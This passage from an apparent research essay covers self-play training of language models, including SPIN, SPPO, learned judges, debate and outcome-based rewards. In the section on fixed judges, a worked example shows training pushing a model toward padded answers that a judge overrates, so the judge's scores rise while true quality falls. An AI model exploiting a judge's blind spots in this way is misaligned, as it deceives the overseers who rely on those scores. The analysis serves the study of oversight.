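Using both helped far more than the separate gains would suggest. Most of the improvement, though, was on bugs made by language models.

| Source of the bug | Self-play | Self-play with both anchors |
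|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Model's code edited by a person | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 12.6% | 21.3% |

The gain on purely human bugs is fewer than two programs out of 127. The experiment is therefore good evidence for basing practice on the tasks a model will face, but weak evidence that the reference bugs must come from humans. A reference pool of only human bugs gave the best result on human bugs, 67.5 per cent, but only 11 to 12 per cent on bugs made by models. Even 50 reference bugs improved on ordinary self-play, and larger pools helped more.

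*GASP* (2026) bases practice on problems the solver cannot yet do. The proposer is given a hard programming question and writes an easier version, then writes a harder variant of that version without access to the original. As the solver improves, the new questions are meant to approach the original until it becomes solvable. This resembles the theorem-proving loop in which the proposer was given unsolved theorems. In that loop, the target theorems made more difference than the Guide's quality rubric.

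### When human answers become a ceiling

In these systems, human material guides the practice. SPIN, a 2024 method for language models, makes human answers the goal itself. The current model writes an answer to each question in a fixed dataset, and training teaches the next version to favour the human answer over the one the model wrote. It does this by increasing

β ln(π(y)/πₖ(y)) − β ln(π(y′)/πₖ(y′)),

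where y is the human answer, y′ is the model's answer, πₖ is the current model, π is the next one and β is a positive constant. The expression grows when the next version gives the human answer more probability than before and its own old answer less.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that this kind of self-play is a form of imitation. One part of the process learns to tell human answers from the model's, while the other learns to produce answers that can't be told apart from human ones. If the second part succeeds completely, no consistent difference remains and learning stops. At best, the model therefore answers like the people who wrote the dataset's answers.

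Even before that point, the model's answers to some questions may be as good as the human ones or better, but training still treats them as worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues limit how much any one comparison can count, and report more stable training and better scores. This reduces the damage from bad comparisons but doesn't raise the limit on how good the model can get, because training still aims to match the dataset.

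Training on human data doesn't always limit a system to human skill. AlphaStar first learned from human replays and was rewarded for following strategies sampled from them, but it was also rewarded for winning, so it could become better than the players it had copied. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and overtook a network trained to predict human moves. To surpass human data, a system needs a reward that scores better answers above the human ones.

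### Preference as the payoff

One way to reward such answers is to have the judge choose between two of them. Two copies of a model answer the same request, and each tries to write the answer the judge prefers. Human preference then determines the payoffs in a two-player game. These payoffs always add up to the same total, so the theory of zero-sum games applies.

The usual alternative gives every answer a separate score. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that answer y beats answer y′ is

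e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y′))),

where r is the score. If people prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C about 84 per cent of the time. But preferences can loop, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. If people instead prefer C to A 70 per cent of the time, no set of scores can fit. The equilibrium is then to give each answer a third of the time, because no answer is preferred to that mixture more than half the time.

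Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, look for this equilibrium with the multiplicative-weights rule. Their method, SPPO, has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each request.
2. A judge estimates how often each answer would beat the others.
3. Training raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lowers the rest.
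4. The new model writes the next set of answers.

In the ideal case, each update multiplies the probability of an answer with win rate w by about e^(η(w − ½)), where η is the step size. If η is 1, an answer that wins 80 per cent of its comparisons becomes about 1.35 times as likely.

In theory, the duality gap of the average policy over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. As in other games, this bound guarantees little about the latest policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) addresses this by having the model compete against a blend of its current and past versions. It proves that the latest policy converges when the policy is a simple table of probabilities, though to the equilibrium of a game with a regularisation penalty. It also tests neural-network versions of the method on text summarisation.

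SPPO used 60,000 prompts and no new human answers. Against GPT-4 Turbo, a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.5 per cent, and a Llama model with 8 billion reached 38.8 per cent. Both had gained more than 11 points. During training, PairRM, a separate model with 0.4 billion parameters, judged the answers in place of human judges.

The reason is the number of comparisons. Five answers to each of 60,000 requests make 600,000 pairs. At one minute per pair, a person would need 10,000 hours to judge them all once.

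### Why a fixed judge goes wrong

A learned judge is much cheaper than human judges, but training pushes the model towards whatever answers the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. Suppose a model writes plain answers that deserve 7 out of 10, clear ones that deserve 8 and padded ones that deserve 5. The judge scores the plain and clear answers correctly but gives padded ones 9. At first, 79 per cent of answers are plain, 20 per cent clear and 1 per cent padded. Under multiplicative weights with a step size of 1, the results are as follows.

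| Rounds of training | Padded answers | Judge's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 5% | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 19% | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 46% | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 72% | 8.7 | 5.8 |

The judge looked accurate at first because padded answers, the one kind it misjudged, were rare. Training then made them common. Quality rises in the first round and declines later, but an early test would show only the rise, and the judge's score never shows the decline.

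Fresh human ratings help because they cover the answers the model writes now. In a sample of 1,000 answers, people would have seen about ten padded ones at the start and about 190 after two rounds. Suppose the developer retrains the judge on these ratings and it learns to score padded answers 5. One more round then cuts the share of padded answers from 19 to about 2 per cent and raises true quality to 7.8. The developer would have to repeat this as training exposed new mistakes, but would not need people to rate every answer.

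Length, formatting or a confident tone can mislead models used as judges. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models on 150 comparisons chosen to mislead them in these ways. Without guidance, the models averaged between 36 and 54 per cent correct, so none did much better than guessing. Written criteria raised the averages to between 64 and 84 per cent. These figures don't represent the models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but a model in training also tends to find cases that mislead its judge.

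There is some evidence of the same problem in preference training. Wu, Sun and colleagues report that when models were trained repeatedly to score well with the judge PairRM, two related methods tended to make them worse on other benchmarks. SPPO did not. However, *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the size of a win in SPPO is poorly calibrated, and adjusts it based on how similar the two answers are in meaning. Without this adjustment, the judge could give one answer a large win over another that says nearly the same thing.

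New human ratings cannot remove errors that the raters share with the judge. If raters also like padded answers, retraining on their ratings will strengthen the mistake. Raters also get tired, disagree with each other and sometimes contradict themselves, and they may miss a subtle error in a long proof or program.

### Debate between copies

Debate is a proposed way to help judges answer questions they could not settle alone. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. The judge may be a person or a model trained on human decisions.

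Suppose both copies have seen a calculation 200 lines long. One says the result is right, and the other says line 120 contains a mistake. The judge then needs to check only line 120. If false claims are usually easier to expose than to defend, arguing honestly should win.

This works only if at least one copy notices the error, and copies of the same model may have the same blind spots, as KataGo did with rings of stones. The judge must also respond to good arguments more than to confident or skilful ones. If tone can mislead a fixed learned judge, self-play rewards both debaters for using that tone. Debate may make each human judgement more useful, but it still needs fresh human judgements to keep a learned judge accurate.

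### Rewards from outcomes

A developer can avoid using judges when a task has a clear result. A program passes or fails its tests, Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a game has a winner. These checks take little effort to repeat, don't become less reliable with repetition, and can recognise solutions that no person has found. Ataraxos became superhuman at Stratego with only the game's results as a reward.

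In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that systems use to improve themselves, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's self-assessment at the bottom. They found that the strongest improvements came with the strongest signals. Training on self-generated data worked for code and maths, but results degraded where answers could not be checked. They sorted the papers mainly by automatic rules, so the survey is better evidence of this broad pattern than of exact differences between methods.

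The pattern may also reflect which tasks researchers have studied. Yu, Mou and colleagues found that most studies of language-model self-play concern tasks with checkable answers. Much less is known about how much self-play with good human feedback could improve creative writing or open-ended conversation.

Outcome checks are unavailable or incomplete for many valuable tasks, such as giving advice. A scientific project may take years to produce a result, and by then it may be unclear which decisions led to it. Tests for a program can also miss faults that matter to its users. The code-repair experiment shows that even when each attempt is checked soundly, the proposer does not learn from those checks which tasks matter. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what to evaluate as a separate problem that better checking cannot solve.

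### How often outside input is needed

R-Few and Anchored Self-Play both benefited somewhat from a small amount of outside material, but those comparisons varied the amount, not how often it entered the loop. Tron's history is closer to a test of frequency. During the first 40,000 games, the background process ran for about 20 generations on average between rounds of human selection. Funes later lengthened the interval to about 100 generations. Newcomers eventually became much better, but Funes also changed their training opponents, so the improvement cannot be credited to the longer interval alone.

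More evidence suggests that outside input at the start is not enough. Yu, Mou and colleagues tracked models trained with EasyRL, which combines labelled examples with answers the model labels itself. By the third round, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had improved from 37.1 to 40.3 on maths benchmarks, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little gain or made the models worse, which the researchers attribute to errors building up in the models' own labels. Pu and colleagues let a strict task filter start leaking partway through a single run, and the result also suggests that early outside input is not enough, although a task filter is not a human judge.

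The right interval probably depends on how quickly the model's behaviour changes. In the padding example, waiting one round for new ratings would do no harm, while waiting four would lower quality by more than a point. A developer could have people rate a small random sample after every round and collect more ratings when they begin to disagree with the judge. The sample would have to come from the current model, since ratings of old answers would miss the judge's errors that the model has just learned to exploit.
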